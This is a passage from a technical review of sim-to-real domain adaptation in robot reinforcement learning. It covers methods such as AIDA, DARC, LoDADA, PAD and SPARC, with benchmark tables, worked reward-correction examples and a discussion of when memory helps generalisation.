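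The adversarial term also assumes that the same policy produced the source and target trajectories. If a clumsier policy collects the target data, even a perfect mapping will infer clumsy trajectories, which the discriminator can distinguish from the expert's. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the collecting policy until it performed at 77% and 46% of its original level, and the adapted policy's return dropped. The method tolerated moderate differences in friction better. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, performance held up when friction in the source was 1.2 or 1.6 times that in the target, but declined when it was double.

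### AIDA: adaptation from 50 trajectories

Park and Lee's method, AIDA, builds on CODAS but uses only 50 target trajectories. In the first stage, an agent trains in the simulator on states, and a separate network learns the dynamics by predicting the next state from the current state and action. Both are then frozen. The second stage learns the mapping and the decoder from recorded data, with no further interaction in either domain. It uses the alignment loss above and additional training data from the dynamics network.

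To generate this data, AIDA infers a state from a target image and runs the frozen policy and dynamics network from there. These imagined rollouts become less reliable with every step as prediction errors accumulate. A second discriminator therefore classifies each transition as inferred from the target, taken from the source, or imagined. The rollout stops when the probability of the "target" class falls below a threshold, or after 20 steps. The "imagined" class covers transitions that resemble neither the source nor the target. Without it, the discriminator might give such a transition a probability of 0.5, which could be mistaken for a moderately good match.

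For each imagined state that passes this check, the decoder generates an image and the mapping infers a state from that image. The consistency loss is the squared distance between the inferred state and the imagined one, averaged over the steps before the cut-off. The loss depends on target images only indirectly. They supply the starting states, and the decoder learns from them what the target looks like. Without that training, the decoder and mapping could reduce the loss to zero with any invertible encoding of states as images, even if the images were unrealistic.

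Park and Lee ran seven simulated tasks with three random seeds each. The table gives the average return relative to the source expert's, so 1 means the adapted policy did as well in the target as the expert did in the source.

| Task | Paired baseline | CODAS | AIDA | Trained in the target on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.462 | 0.711 | 0.810 | 1.638 |
| Hopper | 0.121 | 0.356 | 0.440 | 0.591 |
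| Swimmer | 0.403 | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.304 |
| Walker2d | 0.101 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.196 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.319 | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.989 |
| Shadow Hand Reach | 0.836 | 0.893 | 0.931 | 0.991 |
| Fetch Reach | 0.453 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.975 |

Park and Lee call the paired baseline behaviour cloning, a term that usually means learning to copy an expert's actions. Here the baseline learns to predict states from images, using pairs of images and true states that the adaptation methods do not receive. The last column gives results for an agent that had unlimited interaction with the target. AIDA did better on every task than both CODAS and the method of Hansen and colleagues, which keeps updating during deployment. On several tasks, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, the difference between AIDA and CODAS was smaller than the variation between seeds.

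AIDA's clear failure was on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. It inferred the robot's states more accurately than CODAS did but scored only 0.058, below the paired baseline's 0.101. Park and Lee attribute the low score to the robot's need to balance, since even a small error in the inferred state can make it fall.

The cut-off for imagined rollouts seems to matter. On Hopper, rollouts of a fixed 5, 10 or 20 steps did no better than using none, and some did worse, while the adaptive cut-off gave the highest return. Generated data did not make up for a severe shortage of real data. On HalfCheetah, AIDA's relative return fell from 0.810 with 50 trajectories to 0.573 with 30, 0.448 with 20 and 0.175 with 10. CODAS fell from 0.711 to 0.058 over the same range. Park and Lee say that AIDA's advantage grows as data becomes scarcer. This is true of the ratio between the two methods' returns, but the absolute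 difference stays between about 0.10 and 0.14.

Fifty trajectories is also a demanding requirement. Park and Lee collected them by running an expert policy in the target for up to 1,000 steps at a time. The expert acted on true simulator states. The states recorded during its runs became the source data and the rendered images became the target data, so the two domains had identical dynamics and the same expert. A developer with a real robot would need someone or something that can already perform the task in the target environment, and would have to record its actions as well as the images.

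### Training on simulated and real data together

Developers who have real demonstrations can also simply train one policy on both kinds of data, which roboticists call co-training. Most of this work uses behaviour cloning in the usual sense, so the policy learns to reproduce demonstrated actions and no reward is involved. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, write the loss as

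$$\mathcal{L}_w = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} .$$

The first term uses the target data, which consists of images paired with the demonstrator's actions. Setting $w$ to zero removes this term, so the policy is trained only in simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) describes this as the zero-shot case of the same formula.

Bousmalis and colleagues had already found that simply mixing simulated and real images helps most when real images are scarce. With 188,094 labelled real images, adding simulated ones raised grasp success from 35% to 58%. Translating the simulated images and aligning the features as well raised it to 69%. With all 9.4 million labelled real images, mixing alone raised success only from 68% to 74%.

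Training on a mix of real and simulated demonstrations remains common. *OpenViTac* (2026) does this for robots with cameras and touch sensors, without pairing the demonstrations or using a loss to align their features. In *DreamFAR* (2026), an operator used a learned simulator to record 75 demonstrations of a robot putting bags of chips into a basket. Adding them to 75 real demonstrations nearly doubled the real-only result, to 63%. That figure comes from one task with 10 trials per policy, and the combined dataset was twice as large, so the experiment does not show how useful a simulated demonstration is compared with a real one.

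Lei and colleagues explain when mixing simulated and real demonstrations should work. In their analysis, the trained policy in effect averages over recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose observations have features similar to those of the current observation. If simulated and real images have completely different features, the simulated demonstrations get almost no weight. If the features are identical, the policy cannot distinguish the domains and mixes actions that suit the simulator with actions that suit the real robot. Mixing should work best when the features are similar enough to share information across domains but different enough for the policy to tell the domains apart.

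In a toy problem with about 30 target samples and 3,000 source samples, the degree of alignment explained around 50% of the variation in error, and the mixing weight $w$ explained about 20%. Lei and colleagues then trained robot policies with 50 target demonstrations per task and about 3,000 generated ones. Better alignment generally went with higher success, but the correlation became negative when the features no longer distinguished the domains. This counts against pursuing perfect alignment, even though a small divergence lowers the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Combining alignment with a way of preserving the distinction between domains improved success by roughly another 20%.

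*Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* addresses a different weakness of alignment. Matching images alone can pair a simulated image with a real one from a different stage of the task. This method also compares the robot's pose, so two images match well only if the arm is in a similar position in both. It can leave simulated situations unmatched if they have no real counterpart. The method improved real-world success by up to 30%.

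Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, return to reinforcement learning and allow the dynamics to differ too. They record 200 target trajectories, then replay the same actions in the simulator from the same visible starting positions, which gives pairs of simulated and real histories. They train an encoder so that paired histories yield similar predicted rewards and next states, then train a policy in simulation on the encoder's output. They note that without the alignment loss the method reduces to co-training.

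On a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, BIFROST succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 33% for co-training by behaviour cloning and 18% for direct transfer from the simulator. Co-training by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards, reached 28%. On a second task, moving the arm to match a reference image, co-training by offline reinforcement learning had a larger error than direct transfer. Deng and Hanna blame errors in the estimated value of actions, which spread from one domain to the other during training. Good results from mixing demonstrations may therefore not carry over to mixing rewarded data. BIFROST has trouble with tasks such as grasping, where a millimetre's difference can make the real gripper hold an object that the simulated one drops. The loss then pulls together two histories with different outcomes.

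### Adapted policies outside their target

Park and Lee favour adaptation over domain randomisation because it corrects the differences actually present, whatever their cause. Randomisation requires someone to decide which simulator features to vary and by how much, so it may miss, for example, a slight camera tint that nobody thought of, even though every target image would contain it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that target data is laborious to collect and often limits the policy to the place where the data was collected. They also warn that image translation can alter details that matter for control, such as the shape of a lane or the position of an obstacle. They instead train small self-driving robots entirely in simulation, and report gains over a standard policy and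 one trained with random variations.

A direct test of their objection would adapt a policy to images from one building, run it in another, and compare it there with a policy that had never received target images. No such test seems to have been published. Evaluations usually use images similar to those used for adaptation. For example, *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) adapts an image encoder with 4,556 photographs of a real corridor. The resulting model chooses the right one of four driving commands almost 91% of the time, but the test images are held-out or slightly altered photographs from the same data collection.

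Coholich and colleagues come closer to testing an unknown target, because they move the camera to positions that the real training images did not cover. In some tasks, adding translated images to the training data raised the success rate from these positions by more than 40 percentage points. However, only the camera position changed, while the robot and its surroundings stayed the same, and the simulator had already supplied views from many positions.

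They also found a trade-off in image quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance from real images where lower is better. A translator trained only on simulated images from the fixed camera position scored 108 on that view and 199 on random views. One trained on simulated images from varied positions scored 182 on the fixed view and 161 on random views. Specialising in the recorded view improved results there and worsened them elsewhere, which fits Yao and colleagues' concern, although each test set had only 128 image pairs.

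Broader real-world data may reduce this dependence. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) trains a policy on robot actions from simulation and real-world images from recordings of people doing the tasks, then fine-tunes it on a small set of real-robot data. This improved performance on four two-armed tasks in both familiar and held-out scenes.

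## Methods that correct for the target's dynamics

A policy can fail in the target even when its perception works, because its actions have different effects there. A worn motor may push with half its old force, or the floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and aligning images will not fix either problem. Methods for this problem usually make the opposite assumption to image-based methods, namely that the states, actions and rewards are the same in both domains and only the dynamics differ. Developers can correct the source reward, the simulator or the recorded source data, and each correction relies on transitions from the target.

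### Correcting the reward

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduced DARC, which trains a policy in the source but lowers the reward for transitions that are unlikely in the target. In each iteration, the agent collects source transitions with its current policy and takes about one step in the target for every ten in the source. DARC trains two classifiers on the stored transitions to tell the domains apart, then uses their outputs to correct the reward of each source transition. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on the corrected source data. DARC uses target transitions only to train the classifiers, so it needs no rewards from the target.

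For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, the correction is

$$\Delta r(s,a,s') = \log P_T(s'\mid s,a) - \log P_S(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the source and target dynamics. Suppose that a command to step forward works with probability 0.9 in the source but only 0.1 in a target with a worn motor. The correction for a successful step is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2, so a step that earned 1 in the source now earns −1.2. In another target, where the motor is as good as the simulated one, the probability is 0.9 and the correction is 0. The same transition in the same simulator therefore needs a large penalty for one target and none for the other. In the two-road example, the penalty would fall on the short road for target A and on the long road for target B.

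Failed steps get the opposite correction, a bonus of 2.2, because they happen 10% of the time in the source and 90% of the time in the worn-motor target. Averaged over both outcomes in the source, the command receives a penalty of about 1.76. This average penalty is the KL divergence between the two dynamics, the same measure that appears in the bound from *DADiff*. DARC thus steers the agent away from actions whose effects differ between the domains, unless the reward outweighs the penalty.

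### How two classifiers yield the correction

Developers rarely know either probability, but DARC needs only their ratio. The first classifier looks at $s$, $a$ and $s'$ and estimates the odds that the transition came from the target. The second makes the same estimate from $s$ and $a$ alone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')} = \frac{P_T(s'\mid s,a)}{P_S(s'\mid s,a)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a)} .$$

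Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that $\Delta r$ is the first classifier's log-odds minus the second's.

Suppose the agent has tried the step command ten times as often in the source as in the target. The second classifier gives odds of 1 to 10 for the target. For a successful step, the first classifier gives odds of 1 to 90, because success is also nine times less likely in the target. The log-odds are −4.5 for the first classifier and −2.3 for the second, so the difference is −2.2, as before. The first classifier alone would have given a penalty of 4.5, partly because source data are more plentiful. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier, performance dropped considerably.

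With no target transitions, every example has the label "source". Both classifiers can bring their loss close to zero by always predicting "source", which pushes both log-odds towards minus infinity. The difference between the log-odds then depends on arbitrary details of training and carries no information about any target. A developer could set the correction to zero instead, but the method would then be ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

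### What the guarantee requires

DARC assumes that any transition possible in the target is also possible in the source, though the source may allow transitions that the target does not. For example, the simulator may let a robot walk through a space that a wall occupies in the target. If the target allowed transitions that the source did not, the best target policy might depend on behaviour that the agent could never practise. Eysenbach and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs sufficiently random source dynamics, and they suggest adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators.

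They also assume that the best target policy $\pi^*$ earns a similar return in both domains, with a difference of at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. Their theorem then guarantees that

$$\eta_T(\pi_{\text{DARC}}) \ge \eta_T(\pi^*) - 4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2} .$$

Here $\eta_T$ is the return in the target, including the algorithm's bonus for varied actions, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest such return for any trajectory. The quantity $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two dynamics, summed over an episode. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.005 allows a loss of 0.2, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.125 allows a loss of 1, which is the full range of returns, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

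The theorem applies to a policy that is optimal for the exact correction, but in practice the classifiers only estimate that correction. The proof also wrongly infers from similar returns that $\pi^*$ avoids the changed transitions. A policy could earn the same return in both domains through different trajectories, and the correction would still penalise it. The guarantee is safer to rely on when the best target policy mostly uses transitions that the domains share.

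### DARC in simulated robots

In a toy archery task, the source is an outdoor range where the wind usually blows from left to right, and the target is an indoor range. The best aim is 0.8 degrees to the left outdoors and straight ahead indoors. The angle that maximised the corrected outdoor reward worked well indoors, though poorly outdoors. The classifiers were trained on 10,000 shots from each range, so target data was plentiful.

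The main tests used a simulated arm with seven joints, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. Each robot worked normally in the source but had one broken joint in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues chose the joint whose failure most reduced the performance of a policy trained only in the source. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah earned rewards for running in either direction, but the target had a wall about three metres behind it.

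On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the eventual return of an agent trained directly in the target, using a fifth to a tenth of the target experience. Training only in the source gave considerably lower returns. But fine-tuning a source policy in the target did about as well as DARC on the arm and on HalfCheetah with the dead joint. DARC also worked on the wall task, even though that task breaks the assumption about possible transitions, since the robot can bounce off the wall only in the target.

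Eysenbach and colleagues describe the target data as "only a handful of transitions". They collected only one target step for every ten source steps, or every thirty in the wall task, but at ten to one, a run of a million source steps still includes 100,000 target steps. These steps also come from policies that are still learning, which a developer may not want to run on an expensive robot.

One experiment on the arm shows what the correction does during training. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent learned from the uncorrected reward while the researchers recorded what the correction would have been. The correction became steadily more negative because the agent was learning to rely on the joint that does not work in the target. Once the agent began to use it, the correction rose, reaching zero after about a million steps. By then the classifiers could no longer distinguish the agent's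 movements in the source from movements in the target.

In another test, a humanoid robot received no task reward. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended when the robot fell. DARC learned to keep the robot standing for nearly the whole episode, because an episode could continue after a fall only in the source.

### Fitting the simulator to the target

DARC leaves the simulator unchanged. If developers can adjust the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, they can use target data to make it more realistic. SimOpt (Chebotar et al., 2019) repeatedly trains a policy over a range of simulator settings, runs the policy on the real robot, and shifts the range towards settings that reproduce what the robot did.

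Offline domain randomisation works from a fixed set of recorded transitions, so nobody has to run a half-trained policy on the robot. In Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, the method fits a bell-shaped distribution $p_\phi$ over the simulator's parameters $\xi$ by choosing the $\phi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in D} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

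Here $D$ is the target dataset and $P_\xi$ is the simulator's dynamics with parameters $\xi$. The best distribution makes the recorded transitions most probable, and the policy then trains in simulators drawn from that distribution. If $D$ is empty, the sum is zero for every $\phi$, so all distributions fit equally well. Developers must then choose the ranges of $\xi$ themselves, as in domain randomisation without target data.

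Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the fitted distribution narrows to a single point at the true parameters. Their most demanding assumption is that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly. They also assume that the parameters lie within known limits, that the transition probabilities vary continuously with them, and that every candidate distribution gives each recorded transition at least some minimum probability. The data must also be sufficient to distinguish the true parameters from every alternative. Under these assumptions, large errors become increasingly unlikely as data accumulate. With a further assumption, which smooth physics can satisfy, the estimate converges with probability one.

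Some of these conditions can be relaxed. The transitions need not be independent if the process that generates them is stable over time, and a limit on how often very improbable transitions occur can replace the minimum probability. If the true parameters cannot be identified from the data, the estimate approaches the set of all parameters that explain the data equally well. Suppose the dataset records only blocks that slide to a stop on a level floor. How quickly a block slows down depends on friction but not on the block's mass, so only the friction could be estimated from the data, although a policy that has to push the blocks also needs the mass.

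If no simulator setting matches the real system, the method still converges, but only to the distribution that fits the data best. For example, if the simulator has no parameter for a loose joint, the method might compensate by setting the friction too high. The consistency theorem does not guarantee that a policy trained in that simulator will work on the robot.

### The ODRL benchmark

Researchers had been testing methods for changed dynamics on their own environments, so their results were hard to compare. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark in which the source is a standard simulated environment and the target is an altered version of it. Its 80 locomotion tasks use four robots, and the target multiplies friction or gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, restricts the movement of certain joints, or changes the size of limbs or the torso. In another 18 tasks, the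 Ant robot must find its way through a maze with a new layout, and in 24 more, a robot hand has stiff or shortened fingers.

The source and target can each be available for live interaction or only as a fixed dataset. When the target is a fixed dataset, methods receive 5,000 target transitions for locomotion and hand manipulation, and 10,000 for the mazes. Lyu and colleagues keep these datasets small because an agent with plenty of target data might not need the source. In their main test with live interaction, the agent takes a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. Methods are scored only on their return in the target, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

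No method was best across all the changes. PAR, which penalises source transitions according to how differently a learned encoder represents them, did best on locomotion but failed on the robot hand, where only DARC and a related method that reweights source data did comparatively well. No method earned a meaningful return in the mazes. Training a standard algorithm on the pooled data from both domains, with no correction, was often competitive.

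Lyu and colleagues also found no consistent relation between a policy's return in the source and its return in the target. Some methods did well in the source and poorly in the target, and one did the reverse. Developers therefore cannot rely on source returns to choose a method or its settings, and comparing target returns would require more target data.

### Gains since 2024

Recent methods have raised scores on ODRL's tasks but still need target data. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) introduces LoDADA, a method for domains that may agree in some situations and differ in others. LoDADA groups target transitions by the state they lead to and assigns source transitions to the nearest group. A separate classifier in each group estimates how much the dynamics differ there. LoDADA keeps 90% of the source transitions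 in groups with small differences and 70% in groups with large ones. It also encourages the policy to choose actions like those in the target data.

The table gives their results on ODRL's 32 friction and gravity tasks, with 5,000 target transitions and a million source transitions per task. The averages are the totals divided by 32.

| Method | Use of the source data | Total score | Average per task |
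|---|---|---|---|
| BOSA | Restricts training to actions and transitions that the data support | 826 | 25.8 |
| DARA | Corrects rewards as DARC does, but from fixed datasets | 887 | 27.7 |
| IQL | Pools both datasets without correction | 895 | 28.0 |
| IGDF | Keeps source transitions that a learned similarity score favours | 917 | 28.7 |
| OTDF | Keeps source transitions that match target ones closely | 1,007 | 31.5 |
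| DmC | Generates extra data similar to the target's | 1,045 | 32.7 |
| LoDADA | Filters group by group | 1,207 | 37.7 |

LoDADA's total is 15.5% higher than that of the next best method. The fixed-dataset version of DARC did slightly worse than pooling the data without correction, so a sound derivation does not ensure a better policy when the classifiers have only 5,000 target transitions to train on.

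All the scores are also low in absolute terms. Lyu and colleagues report that the policies used to collect the target data performed at about a third to a half of expert level. LoDADA's average score of 37.7 is in the same range. With friction or gravity at five times the normal level, no method scored above 16 on Hopper or Walker2d. Xia and colleagues found that LoDADA still performed fairly well with half the target data, but noticeably less well with 10% to 20% of it (500 to 1,000 transitions).

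Another recent method, *DADiff*, measures the difference in dynamics with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in small steps. It trains the model on target transitions, then adds noise to the outcome of a source transition and measures how badly the model predicts that noise. A large error suggests that the transition does not fit the target. One version of the method subtracts the error from the reward, and another discards the transitions with the largest errors.

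*DADiff* reports that its reward version gave an average improvement of 8.7% across sixteen tasks, and 42.3% on the best one. This version failed badly on a HalfCheetah without thighs and a Hopper with a large head, where discarding transitions worked well. The best weight for the penalty differed between tasks. Each run used a million source steps and 100,000 target steps, the same amounts as ODRL's main test.

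Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, modify source data to keep what is useful in it, rather than discarding it. They train a model on target data to infer which action leads from one state to the next, then use it to replace the action in each source transition with one that would produce the same change of state in the target. For example, if the target robot has a weaker motor and needs a stronger command to lift its leg, the corrected transition contains the stronger command. They also adjust the reward to suit the new action. Because a small target dataset can make the model unreliable, they keep a correction only if, according to a second model also trained on target data, it fits the target's dynamics much better than the original transition.

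Source data may also come from several domains. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) mixes data from four altered versions of each robot and introduces a method called V2A. A filter that scores all the data together may reject good behaviour from a damaged robot because a healthy robot could have achieved a higher return. V2A infers which dynamics produced each trajectory and evaluates its actions by what was possible under those dynamics. Adding V2A to IGDF and OTDF raised their total scores over 24 tasks by 21.4% and 22.2%. Even with this varied source data, the experiments still used 100,000 target transitions, which is a tenth of a standard dataset and far more than ODRL's 5,000.

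### When the target changes after training

The experiments with DARC, LoDADA, DADiff and V2A all evaluate a policy in the same target that supplied its data. They show how well the policy fits that target, but they do not test it in a target the developers had not sampled.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Qiao and colleagues point out that a robot's parts wear out after the data is collected, so even the right target may change. They used IGDF to train a Hopper policy on source and target data, then restricted the robot's joints in the target. Performance fell by 40.9% with a medium restriction and by 72.4% with a severe one. The losses were larger at every level when the policy was trained with only a tenth of the target data. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting,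 since a small sample represents the target's dynamics less accurately.

DROCO trains several models of the target's dynamics. When it learns from a source transition, it penalises the transition according to the worst next state that any of the models predicts. This makes the policy more cautious about small changes in the dynamics.

In tests on HalfCheetah with expert data, OTDF scored higher than DROCO in the unchanged target, 79.6 to 67.4. After a mild change in the robot's limbs, OTDF lost 62.4% of its score and fell to about 30, while DROCO lost 42.1% and fell to about 39. With mildly restricted joints, DROCO's score fell by only 19.3%, but the source data already came from a robot with restricted joints. The change to the limbs is the better test of an unfamiliar target, because neither the source data nor the target data contained anything like it.

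Even so, the changed robots are variations on the sampled target, and DROCO's models learned from data recorded in that target. The comparison also leaves out policies trained without any target data, so it cannot show whether adapting to one target makes a policy perform worse in another than source training alone would.

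## Adapting after deployment has begun

Parts wear out and loads change after developers have finished collecting data from the target environment, so some methods let the policy keep adapting while it runs. These methods need no target data during training because they use the images and transitions that the policy generates once it is running. Whether this counts as generalising to an unseen environment depends on the evaluation rules. Kirk and colleagues accept it as zero-shot transfer if the policy adapts within a single episode and is scored on the whole episode, including mistakes made before it has adapted. *Learning to Generalize* is stricter and requires the policy to stay fixed after training. A network with memory and frozen weights can satisfy both rules, but one that updates its weights after deployment can satisfy only the first.

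### Updating the encoder on site

Hansen and colleagues call their method Policy Adaptation during Deployment, or PAD. Its network has three parts. An encoder $f$ turns each image into features, a control head chooses actions from those features, and a prediction head $g$ takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action led from one to the other. In the source, all three parts train together, using the reward and the prediction loss

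$$\mathcal{L} = \big\| a_t - g\big(f(o_t), f(o_{t+1})\big)\big\|^2 .$$

After deployment there is no reward, but the robot's software still records each action $a_t$, so it can compute this loss. At each step, PAD adjusts the encoder and the prediction head to reduce the loss slightly. The control head keeps its trained weights.

Suppose someone lays a patterned cloth over the robot's table. If the encoder confuses the pattern with the arm, its features no longer show how the arm moved, and $g$ predicts the wrong action. Reducing this error pushes the encoder to pick out the arm again, which the control head also requires. PAD depends on this overlap because no term in the loss measures task performance.

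PAD improved generalisation in 31 of 36 test environments and outperformed domain randomisation in most of them. The tests included simulated control tasks with altered appearance and a real robot arm. In CRLMaze, a three-dimensional navigation game, updates based on predicting actions made returns much worse. Hansen and colleagues got better results there by training the network to predict how far an image had been rotated. A developer without rewards from the target environment would not know which prediction task to choose.

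Park and Lee included PAD in their tests of AIDA, where the gap between simulator states and target images was much larger than the one PAD was designed for. PAD's return relative to the source expert was 0.573 on HalfCheetah, 0.142 on Hopper and 0.036 on Walker2d. AIDA did better on all three, although only PAD could keep interacting with the target. Every method did badly on Walker2d, so that result is little evidence of a weakness specific to PAD.

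A more recent method uses a signal closer to reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train the policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Developers often discard the critic after training, but TEMPO, introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026), keeps it frozen and adjusts the policy during deployment towards actions that the critic rates highly. Because the critic was trained in the source environment, its estimates in unfamiliar conditions can be wrong even when their uncertainty is low, and following them too closely can make the updates unstable. TEMPO therefore favours actions for which the critic's prediction is less certain, and trains mostly on the stored observations that the critic rates lowest.

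Four minutes of adaptation with TEMPO raised a four-legged robot's average score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150, when the robot had weights attached to its legs. The policy had trained on flat ground without randomisation, which left plenty of room for improvement. The scored trials lasted three seconds each and did not include the four minutes of practice, so this test does not meet the single-episode standard.

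### Inferring the context from recent history

A policy can also adjust with its weights frozen if its input includes recent history. A heavy car takes longer to stop than a light one with the same brakes, so a few seconds of braking provide some evidence of the car's mass. Biedenkapp adds that such a policy can track a context that changes during an episode.

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, trains such a policy in two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies the context $c$, such as the masses and friction coefficients. A context encoder $\psi$ compresses it into a short vector $z=\psi(c)$, and an expert policy learns to act from this vector and the current observation. In the second stage, the developers freeze the expert and train a history adapter $\phi$ to produce the same vector from $h$, a record of recent observations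 and actions. The adapter minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi(c)-\phi(h))^2\big].$$

After deployment, the adapter's output $\phi(h)$, computed from the history, replaces the context encoding $\psi(c)$. Training uses no target data, but the adapter's output can be useful only if the target environment affects the history in ways similar to those seen in the training contexts.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARC, a method that trains the expert and the adapter together. With RMA, developers must pick one version of the expert before the second stage, and Grooten and colleagues believe the adapter can overfit to that version. In SPARC, the adapter learns from an expert that keeps improving. The policy that uses the adapter also collects the training experience, so training can correct the errors this policy would make in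 use.

Both methods try to reconstruct a summary of the whole context. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a policy that will not change after training needs only the part of the context that is relevant to its behaviour. For instance, a policy that never drives a car above 50 km/h does not need information about how the car would handle at 200 km/h.

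### SPARC on 100 unfamiliar cars

Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their physical features were, trained policies on the most ordinary 80%, and held out the other 100 or so for testing. They chose the final version of each policy by its performance in training conditions, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would require.

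For each policy, the table gives the share of held-out cars that completed a lap, followed by the lap time relative to the game's built-in driver. An unfinished lap counts as 2.0.

| Policy | Input in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Current observation | 95.2%, 1.064 | 81.9%, 1.175 | 100%, 0.956 |
| History only | Observation and history | 92.6%, 1.083 | 86.7%, 1.120 | 99.3%, 0.955 |
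| RMA | Observation and history | 97.1%, 1.056 | 78.0%, 1.300 | 100%, 0.967 |
| SPARC | Observation and history | 98.1%, 1.049 | 89.0%, 1.120 | 100%, 0.963 |
| Oracle | Observation and the car's true features | 90.9%, 1.135 | 89.6%, 1.118 | 85.3%, 1.135 |

SPARC completed laps with more unfamiliar cars than any other policy that lacked the true features, but its lead was small. The memoryless policy was slightly faster than SPARC on the rallycross track, and it was also slightly faster on all three tracks with the cars used in training.

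The oracle was the fastest policy with the training cars but performed poorly with many of the unfamiliar ones, probably because their features lay outside the range the network had learned to interpret. Giving a policy the exact context is therefore not enough if it has not learned how to use it.

Memory made a larger difference on HalfCheetah, one of three simulated robot tasks with winds beyond the training range. SPARC's average return there was 10,018, compared with 9,034 for RMA and 5,725 for the memoryless policy. On Walker2d, SPARC barely beat the memoryless policy, and on Hopper, a policy trained on history alone did slightly better than SPARC.

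A memoryless policy may do well in such tests because the current state already reveals the context. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured this in a small grid world where a hidden wind pushes the agent. Averaged over the interior of the grid, knowing the wind would improve predictions of the next state by 0.87 nats, a unit of information. At the positions a randomly moving agent actually visited, the improvement was only 0.08 nats, mostly because the agent had drifted with the wind, so its position revealed the wind's direction. When they moved the agent to a random position every ten steps, the improvement rose to 0.41 nats. They trained no policies, but their result means a small gain from a context encoder can be due to either an easy benchmark or a weak encoder.

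### Why a new environment is only partly observed

Memory can help even if each observation contains the full state of the environment. An agent that has trained on 200 levels of a game may see everything in a new level and still not know which door opens. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat the environment itself as the hidden variable. Their advice to do well across all the environments $\mathcal{M}$ that fit the training experience $D$ then means maximising

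$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M}\mid D)}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M})\big],$$

the average return over those environments, weighted by how plausible each one is given $D$. This is a partially observed problem, and such problems often reward actions that gather information. The best policy therefore generally needs a memory, so that it can use what it finds out. Standard training gives little incentive to learn this behaviour, because an agent that already knows its training levels has nothing left to find out.

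A change to the two-road example shows the value of memory. The short road, with a reward of 10, is still blocked in target A, and the long road, with a reward of 6, is still blocked in target B, but the van can now turn back at a barrier for a penalty of 1. If it tries the short road first, it earns 10 in B, where that road is open. In A it meets the barrier, turns back and takes the long road, earning $6-1=5$.

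| Plan | Target A | Target B | Average if 80% of towns resemble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road, with no turning back | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Random choice at every visit to the junction (short with probability 2/3) | 4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Short road first, then the other | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Long road first, then the other | 6 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Told in advance which road is open | 6 | 10 | 9.2 |

A van without memory can't tell a return to the junction from its first arrival. If it always picks the short road, it will keep driving back to the barrier in town A forever. Choosing at random eventually gets it through, and 2/3 is the best probability for this mixture of towns, but the van sometimes tries the blocked road again. Remembering the barrier raises the average from 8.4 to 9, close to the 9.2 a van with full information would earn.

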